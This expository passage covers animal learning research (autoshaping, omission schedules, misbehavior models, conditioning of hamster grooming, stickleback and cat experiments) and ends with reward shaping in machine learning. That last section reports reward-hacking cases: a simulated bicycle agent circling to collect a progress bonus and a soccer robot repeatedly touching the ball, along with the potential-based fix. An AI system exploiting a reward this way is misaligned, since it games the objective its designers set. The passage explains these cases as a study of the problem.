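Skinner may have been watching mostly interim activities. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) matched the habits Skinner reported to Staddon and Simmelhag's categories. Skinner's birds turned, stepped from side to side, thrust their heads into an upper corner and brushed at the floor, but none of the habits he listed corresponds to pecking the wall. If these acts came soon after food and ended well before the next delivery, coincidence with food could hardly have strengthened them. But Skinner also described a bird that got food once a minute and hopped from its right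 foot to its left. It started 10 to 20 seconds after eating and kept going until the next food came, so this was a terminal response other than pecking. Coincidence may explain some individual habits like this one, but it doesn't explain why four birds all ended up pecking.

In other experiments, reviewed in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response-independent schedules*, pigeons learned to peck a key for food that became available at intervals, and then got food at similar intervals without having to peck. In many of these studies key pecking fell, often almost to zero, even though the birds had been pecking just before each delivery and chance pairings of pecks with food should have maintained it. Some of the missing pecks may have landed elsewhere. Staddon and Simmelhag's birds pecked about as often without a requirement as with one, but without it they spread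 their pecks over the wall, where a switch behind the key would not have registered them. The requirement may therefore affect where a pigeon pecks more than how often.

### A light that made pigeons peck

In 1968 Brown and Jenkins lit a key on the wall for a few seconds and then gave pigeons grain, whether or not the birds had touched the key. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* reports that 68 of their 70 birds pecked the key within 160 trials, and that most first pecked it between trials 20 and 40. Pigeons in control groups, for which the light did not come before food, did not reliably peck the key.

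Psychologists call this effect *autoshaping*, because the birds come to peck the key without a trainer rewarding successive approximations. A response has to occur before it can be reinforced, and here Pavlovian conditioning produced the first one. *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) notes that pigeons come to peck a key reliably sooner with this procedure than when they get food only for pecking.

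How the pigeons pecked depended on the reward. In *The Form of the Auto-Shaped Response with Food or Water Reinforcers* (1973), Jenkins and Moore filmed pigeons with a high-speed camera, measured how hard they struck the key and asked judges to rate the movements. Hungry birds struck a key that signaled grain as if picking up grain, while thirsty birds pecked a key that signaled water as if drinking. Lamon and Zeigler (1988), in *Control of pecking response form in the pigeon*, later measured the force and duration of the pecks, how far the beak opened and whether the eyes closed. Only the opening of the beak reliably distinguished food pecks from water pecks, so the key pecks did resemble eating and drinking, but in fewer respects than the films suggested.

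This looks like stimulus substitution. Staddon and Simmelhag thought the idea described most of the pecking they saw, but listed difficulties with it. One might expect a pigeon that simply anticipated grain to peck at the feeder, where the grain appears, rather than at a key or a patch of wall. Rachlin had also autoshaped key pecking with a reduction in electric shock as the reward, and shock does not obviously make pigeons peck.

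A simpler objection to any Pavlovian explanation was that food arrived moments after a pigeon first pecked the key. Pavlovian conditioning might therefore have produced the first peck, and ordinary reinforcement the rest.

### Pecks that canceled the food

Williams and Williams tested this in 1969 with an *omission schedule*, in which a certain act cancels the reward. They lit a key and then delivered food, as in autoshaping, but if the pigeon pecked the key, the light went off and no food came on that trial. A pigeon could therefore get all the food by not pecking the key. Researchers call this procedure *negative automaintenance*.

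According to Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, most of the birds pecked less than they would have in ordinary autoshaping but never stopped, and they lost a substantial amount of food. Only one bird, P19, collected more than 90 percent of the available food. All but three of the pigeons had no earlier training with the key light, so most of them started pecking under a rule that never rewarded it.

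Williams and Williams then checked that the birds pecked the light only when it signaled food. In their third experiment, a second key lit up and went dark with the first, but pecks at it had no effect. The birds pecked mainly at this second key and so got more food. When the experimenters swapped the roles of the two keys without warning, the birds soon switched. They could evidently learn which key to peck but not to stop pecking.

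The fourth experiment added a key that stayed lit all the time and changed position after each trial. Pecks at this key were harmless too, and birds pecked it when it was the only key. But when they could also peck a key that lit up only before food, they preferred that one, even if pecking it canceled the food. A harmless key therefore had to signal food equally well to draw pecks away from the harmful one.

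Reward for pecking cannot explain these results. Food never followed a peck on the same trial, and it followed every trial on which the bird did not peck. Reinforcement should therefore have strengthened whatever the bird did instead of pecking. Food on later trials did follow earlier pecks, but it always came sooner after the bird had not pecked, so delayed reinforcement also favors not pecking. Accidental reinforcement cannot explain the results either, because the schedule prevented food from coinciding with a peck.

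The light, on the other hand, did predict food on trials when the bird didn't peck it. These trials strengthened the association between light and food, which led the bird to peck. Each peck then weakened the association, because no food followed the light. On this account, pecking should persist, but at a lower level than in ordinary autoshaping.

### Other explanations for the pecking

A peck turned off the key light, which normally went off just as food arrived, so the darkening of the key might have become a conditioned reinforcer that kept the pigeons pecking. Schwartz, in *The Role Of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement In The Maintenance Of Keypecking*, removed this possibility by leaving the light on after a peck until the time for food had passed. The pigeons still pecked on 50 to 66 percent of trials, although they lost the food each time they did.

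Pigeons seem to notice that their pecks lose them food, even though they keep pecking. In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams compared two kinds of trial within the same birds. On red-key trials, a peck canceled the food. On white-key trials, food came as often as the bird had obtained it on red-key trials, whether or not the bird pecked. The pigeons pecked the red key less than the white one, so the loss of food reduced their pecking but did not stop it.

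Schwartz also asked whether pigeons would peck to avoid something unpleasant. In *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons By A Food Avoidance* (1973), one key color signaled food and another signaled an electric shock, and a peck canceled whichever was due. The pigeons pecked on food trials and lost the food, but didn't peck on shock trials, when it would have spared them the shock. If consequences had controlled their pecking, they would have pecked only on shock trials.

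*Negative automaintenance omission training is effective* (Sanabria and colleagues, 2006) is the most serious challenge to the original result. Sanabria's team put 12 pigeons on an omission schedule for 17 to 27 sessions. Before that, some birds had 14 to 16 sessions of ordinary autoshaping, some had 168 to 237, and others had a few sessions in which pecking earned food. Pecking almost disappeared under all of these conditions, falling to an average of 1.3 pecks a minute. According to Lesaint and colleagues, Sanabria's team reported that the remaining pecking did not differ significantly from what is left after ordinary extinction.

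The two procedures differed. In Sanabria's, the key stayed lit for a fixed time and a bird could peck it repeatedly in one trial, so a rate per minute is hard to compare with a share of trials. But Schwartz's birds also pecked persistently at a key that stayed lit, so this difference cannot fully explain the results. An omission schedule evidently suppresses pecking very well in some pigeons and poorly in others.

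### A model of the competition

Dayan and colleagues turned the conflict into a small model of reinforcement learning. On each trial the bird either withholds its peck (N, for "no go") or pecks (G, for "go"). The reward *r* is 1 if food comes and 0 if it does not. The bird learns three values:

- *v*, the average reward per trial, whatever the bird does;
- *q*_N, the average reward when it withholds;
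- *q*_G, the average reward when it pecks.

All three start at zero. After each trial, *v* changes by η(*r* − *v*), where η is a learning rate. The value of the act the bird just chose changes in the same way, and the value of the other act does not change.

If only learned consequences mattered, the strength of each act would be its *advantage*, meaning how much better it is than average: *q*_N − *v* for withholding and *q*_G − *v* for pecking. The model adds an innate urge to peck that equals *v*, so the more food the bird expects when the light comes on, the stronger the urge. A weight ω between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the urge and the learned advantages:

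strength of withholding = (1 − ω)(*q*_N − *v*)

strength of pecking = (1 − ω)(*q*_G − *v*) + ω*v*

Subtracting the second line from the first removes *v* from the learned part and leaves (1 − ω)(*q*_N − *q*_G) − ω*v*. The probability *p* that the bird withholds depends on this difference:

*p* = σ(μ[(1 − ω)(*q*_N − *q*_G) − ω*v*]), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. The number μ sets how decisively the bird favors the stronger act.

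After long training, the values settle. Withholding always brings food, so *q*_N approaches 1, and pecking never does, so *q*_G approaches 0. The bird gets food on exactly the trials on which it withholds, so *v* approaches *p*. At equilibrium, therefore,

*p* = σ(μ[(1 − ω) − ω*p*]).

The unknown *p* appears on both sides, but we can find it by trying a few values. With μ = 5 and ω = 0.8, the right-hand side becomes σ(1 − 4*p*). This gives 0.27 when *p* is 0.5, which is too low, and 0.45 when *p* is 0.3, which is too high. The two sides agree when *p* is about 0.38. The same calculation for other weights gives the following results.

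| Weight ω on the innate urge | Share of trials on which the bird withholds and gets food |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 2/3 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.24 |

At ω = 0.8, the bird loses more than three-fifths of its food even though it has learned that withholding brings food and pecking does not. Even at ω = 1, when that knowledge has no influence, it withholds on about a quarter of trials, because each lost meal lowers *v*, which weakens the urge to peck.

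At ω = 2/3, the bird withholds half the time whatever the value of μ. If *p* is one half, the bracket is 1/3 − (2/3 × 1/2) = 0, so multiplying it by μ still gives zero. The learned advantage of withholding cancels the urge to peck. A larger μ makes the bird withhold more often below this weight and less often above it. A bird with a strong innate urge therefore loses more food the more consistently it picks whichever act is stronger.

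The model shows that accurate learning and persistent pecking can occur together, but it does not measure the urge in any real pigeon, because Dayan and colleagues chose the weights to illustrate the effect. They expected evolution to have made ω fairly high, since approaching signs of food is usually beneficial. Dayan and Seymour develop this reasoning in *Values and actions in aversion* (2009). Learning can in principle find the best act for almost any situation, but it has a drawback that ready-made responses avoid. Those responses are inflexible, so they can help, harm or make no difference to what the animal has learned.

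Dayan and colleagues found the same conflict in movement toward food. Hershberger (1986) put chicks in a "looking glass" environment, where they had to run away from food to get it, and they could not learn to. Köhler found that a dog that saw food behind a curved fence would run around the fence if he released it far from the food, but would run straight toward the food and get stuck if he released it close to the fence. Dayan and colleagues then simulated an animal that knew the way to food in a maze and switched on a light that the animal associated with food. The light bent the animal's path, and at high values of ω it drew the animal off course from almost anywhere in the maze.

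### A different responsiveness for each act

Enquist and colleagues explain misbehavior with the learning model they used for chains of acts. In that model, the chance of an act depends on β times its learned value. They let β vary with the act and the situation, so an animal can be innately more responsive to the value of some acts than of others.

They tried the idea on a simulated raccoon that had to pick up a token and deposit it for food. Keeping the token had a β of 3, and every other act had a β of 1. The raccoon soon learned to pick up tokens and deposit them. Later it began to hold on to them, and eventually it was unlikely to deposit one.

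Suppose depositing has reached a value of 2, and consider only depositing and keeping. While keeping has a value of zero, its higher β has no effect, because three times zero is zero. The raccoon deposits the token with probability e^2 / (e^2 + e^0) = 0.88. But the token regularly comes before food, so having it gains value, and so does keeping it. If the value of keeping reaches 1.5, the probability of depositing falls to e^2 / (e^2 + e^4.5) = 0.08, even though depositing still has the higher learned value. With a β of 1 for both acts, the probability would be 0.62.

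Enquist and colleagues apply the same idea to autoshaping, in which a peck does not cancel the food. The omission schedule, in which it does, is a harder test. In the model of Dayan and colleagues, the urge to peck depends on how much food the bird expects when the light comes on, regardless of what pecking has led to. In the model of Enquist and colleagues, β multiplies the value of the act, and a peck at the canceling key leads only to a dark key. If the dark period has no value, neither does pecking, and even a high β cannot sustain it. Pecking would then fade, as it did in Sanabria's birds. But another light always follows the dark period, so the dark period may acquire some value, and pecking may acquire value from it. A high β could magnify that value enough to sustain pecking.

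### Animals that approach the signal and animals that approach the food

The disagreement between the pigeon experiments may also reflect differences between individuals, which researchers have studied mostly in rats. If a lever slides into a rat's chamber shortly before each food pellet, some rats, called *sign-trackers*, press and handle the lever, while others, called *goal-trackers*, go to the well where the pellet will drop. Many rats fall in between.

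Iliescu, Hall and colleagues (2018), in *The Nature of Phenotypic Variation in Pavlovian Conditioning*, tested whether the two behaviors respond differently to a change in the rules. For 12 days, 16 rats saw two levers, one of which always came before a pellet. The team divided the rats into eight sign-trackers and eight goal-trackers, then made the other lever the signal for food. Over the next two days, both groups immediately changed their visits to the food well to fit the new rule, but they hardly changed their lever pressing and went on pressing the old lever more than the new one. The difference therefore lay in the behaviors rather than in the type of rat. The team concluded that two learning processes run in parallel in every rat, and that their relative influence varies between individuals.

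Earlier work they cite supports the same conclusion. Rats that had eaten their fill of the food visited the well less but were just as active at the lever. A rat could also be a sign-tracker with a lever that signaled pellets and a goal-tracker with one that signaled sucrose, so the label does not describe a fixed trait. But none of these rats lost food by pressing. Slow adjustment to a new signal is weaker evidence than continuing to respond when responding loses food, and the pigeons in Williams and Williams's third experiment changed keys fairly quickly.

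To explain the conflicting pigeon results, Lesaint and colleagues used a model they had developed for sign-tracking and goal-tracking rats. One part of the model plans ahead and favors acts that lead to food. The other assigns value to individual things, such as the key light or the feeder, and draws the bird toward the one with the most value. A weight sets the balance between the two parts, as in the model of Dayan and colleagues. With a weight of 0.9 on the attraction to things, simulated pigeons lost almost half their food and did not improve. With a weight of 0.2, they pecked a few times and then stopped, like Sanabria's birds and P19.

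The model also explains the choice between keys. Food follows every peck at the harmless key but no peck at the canceling one, so the harmless key gains more value. A key that stays lit between trials, when no food comes, loses value, and so does the feeder, which is always there. The simulated birds therefore prefer a key that lights up only before food.

If individual differences explain everything, though, nearly all of Williams and Williams's pigeons must have been sign-trackers and all of Sanabria's goal-trackers, which would be a remarkable coincidence in two groups of ordinary laboratory pigeons. Lesaint and colleagues suggest that breeding, housing or training might have contributed. They also set the model's parameters by hand and used the same simulated task for both experiments, so they did not test how much the difference in procedure mattered. An experimenter could first sort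 pigeons by whether they approach the key or the feeder in ordinary autoshaping, and then see which ones keep pecking when pecking loses them food.

### How much of the drift the models reproduce

The Brelands' pigs carried coins well for weeks before they began to root them. The model of Dayan and colleagues does not reproduce this early success if ω is fixed. The simulated bird starts by withholding on half of the trials, and at ω = 0.8 the first food delivery lowers that rate. To produce drift, the model would need ω to rise with practice. If ω rose slowly from 0.2 to 0.8, correct withholding would fall from 0.95 to 0.38.

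Dayan and colleagues suggest why the balance might shift in that direction. Early in training, an animal may choose acts by working out where they lead, which would reveal that the innate response loses food. With practice, habit takes over. Habit relies on stored values without considering consequences, so it opposes the innate response less. They did not simulate this change, but they proposed testing it by damaging brain areas that favor either planning or habit. They also expected ω to change as an animal learns how well its innate responses work. If an animal keeps losing food, ω would fall, which would work against drift.

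The model of Enquist and colleagues produces early success followed by decline, with its settings held constant. It is less clear that it can produce months of success. The same learned value makes a token worth picking up and worth keeping, so the decline should start fairly soon after the animal masters the task, unless the animal rarely tries holding on to the token. The model of Lesaint and colleagues reproduces the birds' individual differences and their preference for a harmless key, but its sign-trackers settle into a steady rate of mistakes rather than starting well and getting worse.

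In all three models, the researchers chose in advance which act to treat as innate. They picked pecking for the pigeon and keeping for the raccoon because they already knew what the animals had done. No one could have predicted from the equations alone that a pigeon would peck at the light rather than flap its wings.

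## Hamsters, sticklebacks and cats: natural acts that reward hardly changes

Reinforcement needs an act that already occurs. Hamsters wash their faces and cats lick and scratch themselves without any training, but some of these grooming acts hardly become more frequent when food follows them.

Sara Shettleworth, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, compared how well the same reward works on different acts of golden hamsters. In experiments she reported in 1973 and 1975, she put hungry hamsters in an open enclosure and gave each of them food for one act. Food increased digging, lever pressing, *open rearing* (standing on the hind legs without touching a wall) and *scrabbling* (standing up and scraping at a wall with the forepaws). It had little or no effect on face washing, scratching with a hind leg, or scent marking, in which a hamster presses a gland on its flank against a surface.

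These results had several possible explanations. Hunger and unfamiliar places both make hamsters wash less, so the test conditions may have suppressed washing. Food might strengthen only the acts hamsters use to look for food, since the acts that increased were also the ones that hunger made more frequent. Or grooming might be insensitive to any consequence.

### Working for seeds and nest paper

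Shettleworth (1978), in *Reinforcement and the organization of behavior in golden hamsters*, tested well-fed hamsters in their own cages to remove the effects of hunger and an unfamiliar place. She rewarded them with sunflower seeds, which they hoard, or strips of paper for their nests.

Twelve hamsters worked for seeds in 20-minute sessions, four by open rearing, four by scrabbling and four by face washing. An observer held down a key while the hamster performed its act, and each accumulated second earned a seed at first. A hamster that earned at least 50 seeds in a session then had to perform its act for longer to earn each seed.

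Open rearing and scrabbling increased at once, except in one hamster that hardly scrabbled for four sessions and later lost interest in the seeds. The others routinely collected 90 to 100 seeds or more per session, even as the requirement rose. Face washing increased only slightly and gradually. Three of the four face washers never earned the 50 seeds they needed to move on.

Operant level cannot explain this difference. Before the rewards began, the hamsters washed their faces about as much as they scrabbled, so Shettleworth had similar opportunities to reinforce both acts. General excitement about the seeds cannot explain it either, because none of the three acts increased when she rewarded a different one.

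The contrast was larger with nest paper. Hamsters that reared or scrabbled for paper generally collected 50 or more strips per session. The face washers averaged fewer than five, although they had taken 20 to 30 when the paper was free. But this test was less fair, because hamsters usually wash in their nests, which were at the far end of the cage from the paper, and these hamsters rarely washed to begin with.

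Shettleworth therefore trained five more hamsters and sprayed them with a fine mist of water every five minutes. The spray raised face washing to the level at which other hamsters had reared or scrabbled before training. Rewarding them with paper still did not increase the time they spent washing. Late in the experiment she sprayed them in some sessions and not in others, and in 20 of 25 switches between the two, they washed more in the session with the spray.

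Hunger and an unfamiliar place therefore do not explain the poor results with washing. Nest paper strengthened rearing and scrabbling even though it is not food, which also seems to weaken the idea that reward strengthens only food-seeking acts. Free seeds had not made well-fed hamsters rear or scrabble more, so a reward can strengthen an act that its presence alone does not encourage.

### What the face washers learned

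The hamsters that washed for seeds did gradually learn to stop washing when a seed arrived. At first they went on washing and were slow to collect it, but over time their average bout of washing shrank to about a second. Many bouts were even shorter, and the hamsters often performed them while standing near the feeder. They also did some normal grooming in their nests, and they seldom interrupted this grooming for a seed. When the seeds stopped, their bouts of washing remained shorter than before training, so the arrival of a seed was not the only thing that had shortened them.

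Shettleworth's explanation combines operant and Pavlovian conditioning. If food regularly follows washing, the start of a wash comes to predict food, and expecting food stops the hamster from washing further. The reward would therefore interfere with the behavior it was meant to strengthen, as it did when the Boakes team's rats chewed the ball bearings they had to drop.

In the seed and paper experiments, hamsters collected fewer of the free strips of paper when the spray made them groom, which suggests that grooming and collecting compete. Free seeds reduced scratching, scent marking and grooming of the belly and sides, but not face washing, so being in a place where food arrives is evidently not enough to suppress washing. On Shettleworth's account, washing is suppressed only when the wash itself signals food.

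Expecting food can also change the timing of unrewarded behavior. In *Behavior adaptation to fixed-interval and fixed-time food delivery in golden hamster*, Anderson and Shettleworth (1977) gave hamsters food at regular intervals. Some acts became steadily more likely as the next delivery approached, while others peaked earlier, much as in Staddon and Simmelhag's pigeons. Each act fell into the same group whether the hamsters had to press a lever for food or got it free. When food was not due, they left the feeder and behaved as they normally would in that enclosure.

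The learning model of Enquist and colleagues could represent weak reinforcement of washing with a low β, which sets how strongly behavior responds to learned value. Suppose a hamster chooses between washing, which has acquired a value of 2, and another act with a value of zero. If β is 1, it chooses washing 88 percent of the time. If β is 0.2, it does so e^0.4 / (e^0.4 + 1) = 60 percent of the time, only slightly more than the initial 50 percent. A low β reproduces the small increase in washing but not the shortened bouts, which would require adding something like Shettleworth's Pavlovian process to the model.

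Some psychologists have called grooming "involuntary". Shettleworth thought her results agreed with this, but that the word was little more than a label for them. The word also fits poorly with her finding that punishment affected face washing and scrabbling more than open rearing. A hamster's washing can respond to its consequences, at least when they are unpleasant.

### Sticklebacks that courted a rod

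All of Shettleworth's rewards worked best on the same acts, so her experiments do not show whether washing is hard to increase with any reward or only with the kinds she used. To find out which is true, an experimenter needs one reward that works well on one act but badly on another, and a second reward that works well on both. The Dutch ethologist Piet Sevenster found such a case in the three-spined stickleback, a small fish. In the breeding season, males defend territories, attack rival males and court females with a zigzag dance.

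Sevenster described the experiments in *Incompatibility of Response and Reward* (1973). A male stickleback had to either swim through a ring or bite the tip of a rod. As a reward, he briefly saw either a rival male, which he could threaten, or a female ready to spawn, which he could court. Males learned to swim through the ring for either reward. They also learned to bite the rod for a rival, but bit it much less often for a female. Males working for a female would approach the rod and court it instead.

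A female is an effective reward for swimming through a ring, and a rival is an effective reward for biting, so the difficulty lies in rewarding biting with a female. Sevenster thought that a rod which regularly led to a female came to evoke courtship, and that courtship suppresses biting, which is part of fighting. Swimming through a ring is part of neither courtship nor fighting, so it works with both rewards.

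This resembles the conflict Shettleworth proposed between washing and expecting food, but the evidence is better because each act and each reward serves as a control for the others. It also fits Timberlake's idea that a reward activates a whole system of related behavior. The equivalent for hamsters would be a reward that readily increased face washing, which neither seeds nor paper did.

### Cats that licked or scratched to get out

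Thorndike had noticed something similar in the 1890s. Besides boxes with loops and latches, he used one that he opened himself when the cat groomed. Four cats had to lick themselves and three had to scratch themselves. He chose these acts because they had no natural connection with getting out. He also released a chick whenever it preened.

The chick learned to whirl its head around and poke it into its feathers as soon as Thorndike dropped it into the box. The cats also learned, though sometimes slowly, and Thorndike used one cat's record as his example of a hard association.

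Once a cat had learned to groom soon after entering the box, its grooming became less complete. Licking became a quick turn of the head with one or two movements of the tongue, and scratching became a brief wave of the paw. Thorndike called what was left "a mere vestige of a lick or scratch" and admitted that he did not know why this happened.

The way Thorndike released the cats may be part of the answer. A latch opens only if a cat pushes it hard enough, but he had to judge what counted as a lick. If he opened the door for a feeble lick, the act could shrink simply because less effort earned the same reward.

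That explanation works less well for Shettleworth's hamsters. Her timer added up washing time across bouts, so two half-second washes earned a seed, just as a single one-second wash did. Shorter bouts therefore did not reduce the total washing needed to earn a seed.

When Thorndike sometimes kept the door shut after a feeble lick, the cats did not immediately lick again, though a cat that pressed a thumb latch without success would press it again at once. Saving effort does not explain this either. If the cats had merely found the easiest movement that worked, they should have tried a stronger one when it failed, as Skinner's rats pressed harder after a failure. Perhaps a cat finds it hard to repeat a lick at will without an itch or dirty fur to prompt it, but Thorndike did not test this.

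### A greeting in the puzzle box

Animals groom freely, but reward has only a weak effect on grooming. In another famous cat experiment, by contrast, an act that looked learned may have had little to do with learning.

Edwin Guthrie and George Horton filmed cats escaping from a puzzle box and published the results in 1946. In many trials the door opened when the cat moved a vertical rod. Drawings made from the films show that a cat often held almost the same pose each time it triggered the door, and that the pose differed from cat to cat. Guthrie took this as evidence that animals repeat whatever they last did in a situation. He thought a cat learned to escape in a single trial. On his theory, escape preserved the successful movement only by taking the cat out of the box before another movement could replace it, whereas Thorndike's law of effect held that escape strengthened the movement.

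In 1979 Bruce Moore and Susan Stuttard offered a simpler explanation in a *Science* paper subtitled *Tripping over the cat*. Many of the drawings show cats rubbing against the rod. Cats commonly rub against upright objects when people are present, and Guthrie and Horton had been watching, so the cats may have been greeting them. If so, the sight of a person *elicited* the movement that opened the door, and the cats did not need to learn it.

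Imada, Tsukahara and Imada (1987), in *An Experimental Study of Rod-Touching Behavior in Cats*, tested this by putting four cats in a cage with a thin vertical rod. One often rubbed its head and flank on the rod when an observer was there, but not when she was absent. Another mostly rubbed against the front wall and played with the rod with its paws. The other two sat still in a back corner. In a second experiment, the first two cats moved around the cage to stay close to the observer, and the other two mostly ignored her. Imada and colleagues concluded that rod rubbing is an innate response to people and depends on how attached the cat is to the observer. The first cat behaved as Moore and Stuttard's explanation predicts, but this is evidence from only one animal.

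Lewis (2021), in *Learning Movements by Association without Reinforcement*, defends Guthrie and Horton with two arguments. Each cat had its own way of rubbing, which a shared instinct does not explain. In many other trials, a beam of light replaced the rod, so the cats had nothing to rub against, yet each still tended to repeat its own pose.

The beam trials show that greeting does not fully explain the cats' behavior. Still, an instinct can vary slightly between animals, so a cat could repeat its own style of greeting without having learned it from escaping. The movement could also come from greeting, with experience fixing its details.

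Guthrie thought the cats repeated their poses because escape protected their last movements from being replaced. But as Lewis points out, the experimenter soon puts the cat back in the box, where new movements can replace them. Lewis simulated cats that repeated their last move in each part of a cage, apart from occasional random moves. Over 30 escapes, the typical cat's final five moves recurred about 13 times, while five moves from earlier in the route recurred 17 times. So repetition alone does not make the final movement especially stable.

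An act that regularly precedes a reward may occur because of something else in the room, such as an observer. Hiding the observer, or withholding the reward while the observer stays, would show how much of the cats' rubbing depends on each.

### Preparedness and defense reactions

By 1970 psychologists had collected enough such cases to look for general rules. In *On the Generality of the Laws of Learning*, Martin Seligman proposed that evolution *prepares* each species to learn some associations more easily than others. An animal learns a prepared association after very little experience, an *unprepared* one after more, and a *contraprepared* one only after a great deal or not at all. On this scale, a hungry pigeon is prepared to peck a lighted key for grain, and Thorndike's cats were contraprepared to lick themselves in order to escape.

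Seligman's scale ranks very different experiments in one order, but it has the same difficulty Thorndike faced in defining satisfaction. If slow learning is the only sign that an association is contraprepared, the term describes the slowness without explaining it. Seligman's idea also concerns how easily an animal connects two events. Shettleworth's hamsters had evidently connected washing with seeds, because they stopped washing to collect them, but they still washed little. She did not rule out that washing was also harder than scrabbling to connect with food.

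In the same year, Robert Bolles argued more specifically in *Species-Specific Defense Reactions and Avoidance Learning* that a frightened animal does little except defend itself. A rat does this mostly by fleeing, freezing or fighting. It therefore learns very quickly to run out of a box where it has received electric shocks, but often fails to learn to press a lever to prevent them, although rats readily press levers for food.

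According to Bolles, the rat has trouble with the lever because fear has removed most of the behavior that the experimenter could reinforce. An experiment by Black and Young, which Shettleworth describes, fits this account well. Rats could learn to drink water to avoid a shock, but the contingency alone did not make them drink at a high rate. They did so only if they were also thirsty or the water was sweet.

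An experimenter usually measures an act's operant level by counting how often the animal performs it before training starts, but the reward or shock can itself change that rate. For example, a stickleback that bites freely when it is alone may stop biting when it expects a female. The operant level should therefore be measured under the conditions of training, including whatever the animal has come to expect.

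### Resistant acts that did respond

Several experimenters have managed to condition grooming. Shettleworth cites work reviewed by the Polish physiologist Jerzy Konorski, in which trainers used a stimulus to provoke a grooming movement in dogs and cats, then gave them food. After enough training, the animals made the movement without the stimulus. Her own hamsters did not do this when she stopped spraying them, but they were working for nest paper, a fairly weak reward. Even so, two of the five learned to wash briefly and collect the paper promptly.

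In 1978 John Pearce, Ruth Colwill and Geoffrey Hall reported that food could also reinforce scratching in rats. They had more success when the rats wore collars, which gave them something to scratch at. Scratching where nothing itches produces much less sensation than pressing a lever that moves and clicks. The collar may have made scratching easier for the rat to start or to notice, and either would help reinforcement. In 1984 Iversen and two colleagues conditioned self-grooming in vervet monkeys.

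So reward can change grooming, and a failure to condition an act may reflect the experimenter's method as much as the animal's biology. Timberlake (2001) traces the continuing argument over the limits on what reward can change to a long-standing split between psychologists who look for general laws of learning and those who start from the way each species lives. The successes with grooming support the first group's view that reward can change even unpromising acts, but some of those acts needed extra help, which supports the second group.

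Biology still limits how much reward can change an act, and the limit depends on the combination of act, reward and the animal's state. Hamsters rewarded with seeds came to scrabble for much of a session but barely washed more, even though the rule was the same and both acts started at similar rates. A trainer who knew only those starting rates would have expected reward to increase both.

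## A simulated cyclist that rode in circles: shaping in machine learning

A program that starts reinforcement learning with random movements has the same difficulty as the pigeon that never swiped at the ball. If it gets a reward only for completing a complicated task, it may never get one. Engineers borrowed shaping from animal trainers to get around this, but changed the method.

In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) describes shaping a dog to fetch slippers, but doubts that anyone would want to keep adjusting a robot's rewards by hand in this way. In machine learning, "shaping" has therefore usually meant adding bonuses for signs of progress and leaving them unchanged throughout training.

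Some early work on robots stayed closer to the animal method. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) describes a mobile robot that started with built-in sequences of actions. Well-timed rewards gradually modified these sequences, and the robot learned several distinct tasks from the same innate behavior.

### The bicycle

The best-known failure of a fixed bonus comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their program had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, they rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, according to a passage from their paper quoted in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

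If the goal is far away, one lap of a circle with a 30-meter radius takes the bicycle 60 meters closer to the goal and then 60 meters back. The first half of the lap earned a reward and the second half brought no penalty, so the program could collect the same reward again on the next lap. The learning had worked, because circling was a good way to collect the reward that Randløv and Alstrøm had set up.

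The cyclist's circling is a different failure from instinctive drift, because circling gained it reward, while the Brelands' pigs lost food by rooting their coins. Skinner's pigeon could not have gained this way, because a trainer shaping an animal stops rewarding the early approximations.

In Parr's version of the bicycle story, the bonus is for balancing, but in the passage Klassen quotes, a bonus for progress causes the circling. Parr's other example is a soccer robot that receives a bonus for getting the ball. The robot "vibrates" against the ball, touching it over and over, and never tries to score.

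### A bonus that cancels around a loop

A natural repair is to take the bonus back whenever the bicycle loses the ground it gained. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out exactly what form such a bonus must take. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its *potential*, which is usually higher for states closer to the goal. A move from state *s* to state *s*′ then earns an extra

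*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. At γ = 1, delay makes no difference.

Suppose the program passes through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on up to *s*_T. Its total bonus, discounted back to the start, is

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*_(T−1))] = γ^TΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀).

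Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Without discounting, the total depends only on where the ride starts and ends. With discounting, the first term shrinks toward zero as the ride gets longer, which leaves −Φ(*s*₀). The program cannot change where it started, so the bonus does not favor one route over another.

Klassen illustrates this with a bicycle that has four positions in a row. Each move forward or back earns a reward of −1, and the move from the fourth position to the goal earns 100. Delay does not reduce a reward's value. Suppose every forward move between positions earns a bonus of 3. A trip from the first position to the fourth and back then earns 2 for each of the three forward moves and −1 for each of the three backward moves, a total of 3.

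If the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal has a potential of 9, a forward move is still worth 2, but a backward move is worth −1 − 3 = −4. The lap now loses 6, as it would without any bonus.

| Route | No bonus | Bonus of 3 for each forward move | Bonus from potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One lap, then the goal | 91 | 109 | 100 |
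| Ten laps, then the goal | 37 | 136 | 46 |

With the simple bonus, each extra lap raises the total, so the program does best if it keeps circling and never reaches the goal. The bonus from potentials adds 9 to every route's total, so the ranking of the routes stays the same.

Parr notes that engineers sometimes leave out the γ. This can bring the fault back if later rewards count less. If γ is 0.9 but is left out of the formula, each round trip from a potential of 0 to 3 and back earns 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3. With the full formula, the outward move earns 2.7 and the return loses 3, which counts as 2.7 because it comes one step later, so the two cancel.

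Ng and colleagues also proved that any other bonus for moving between states may make a worse policy look best in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task. They traced several well-known "bugs" in shaping to such bonuses.

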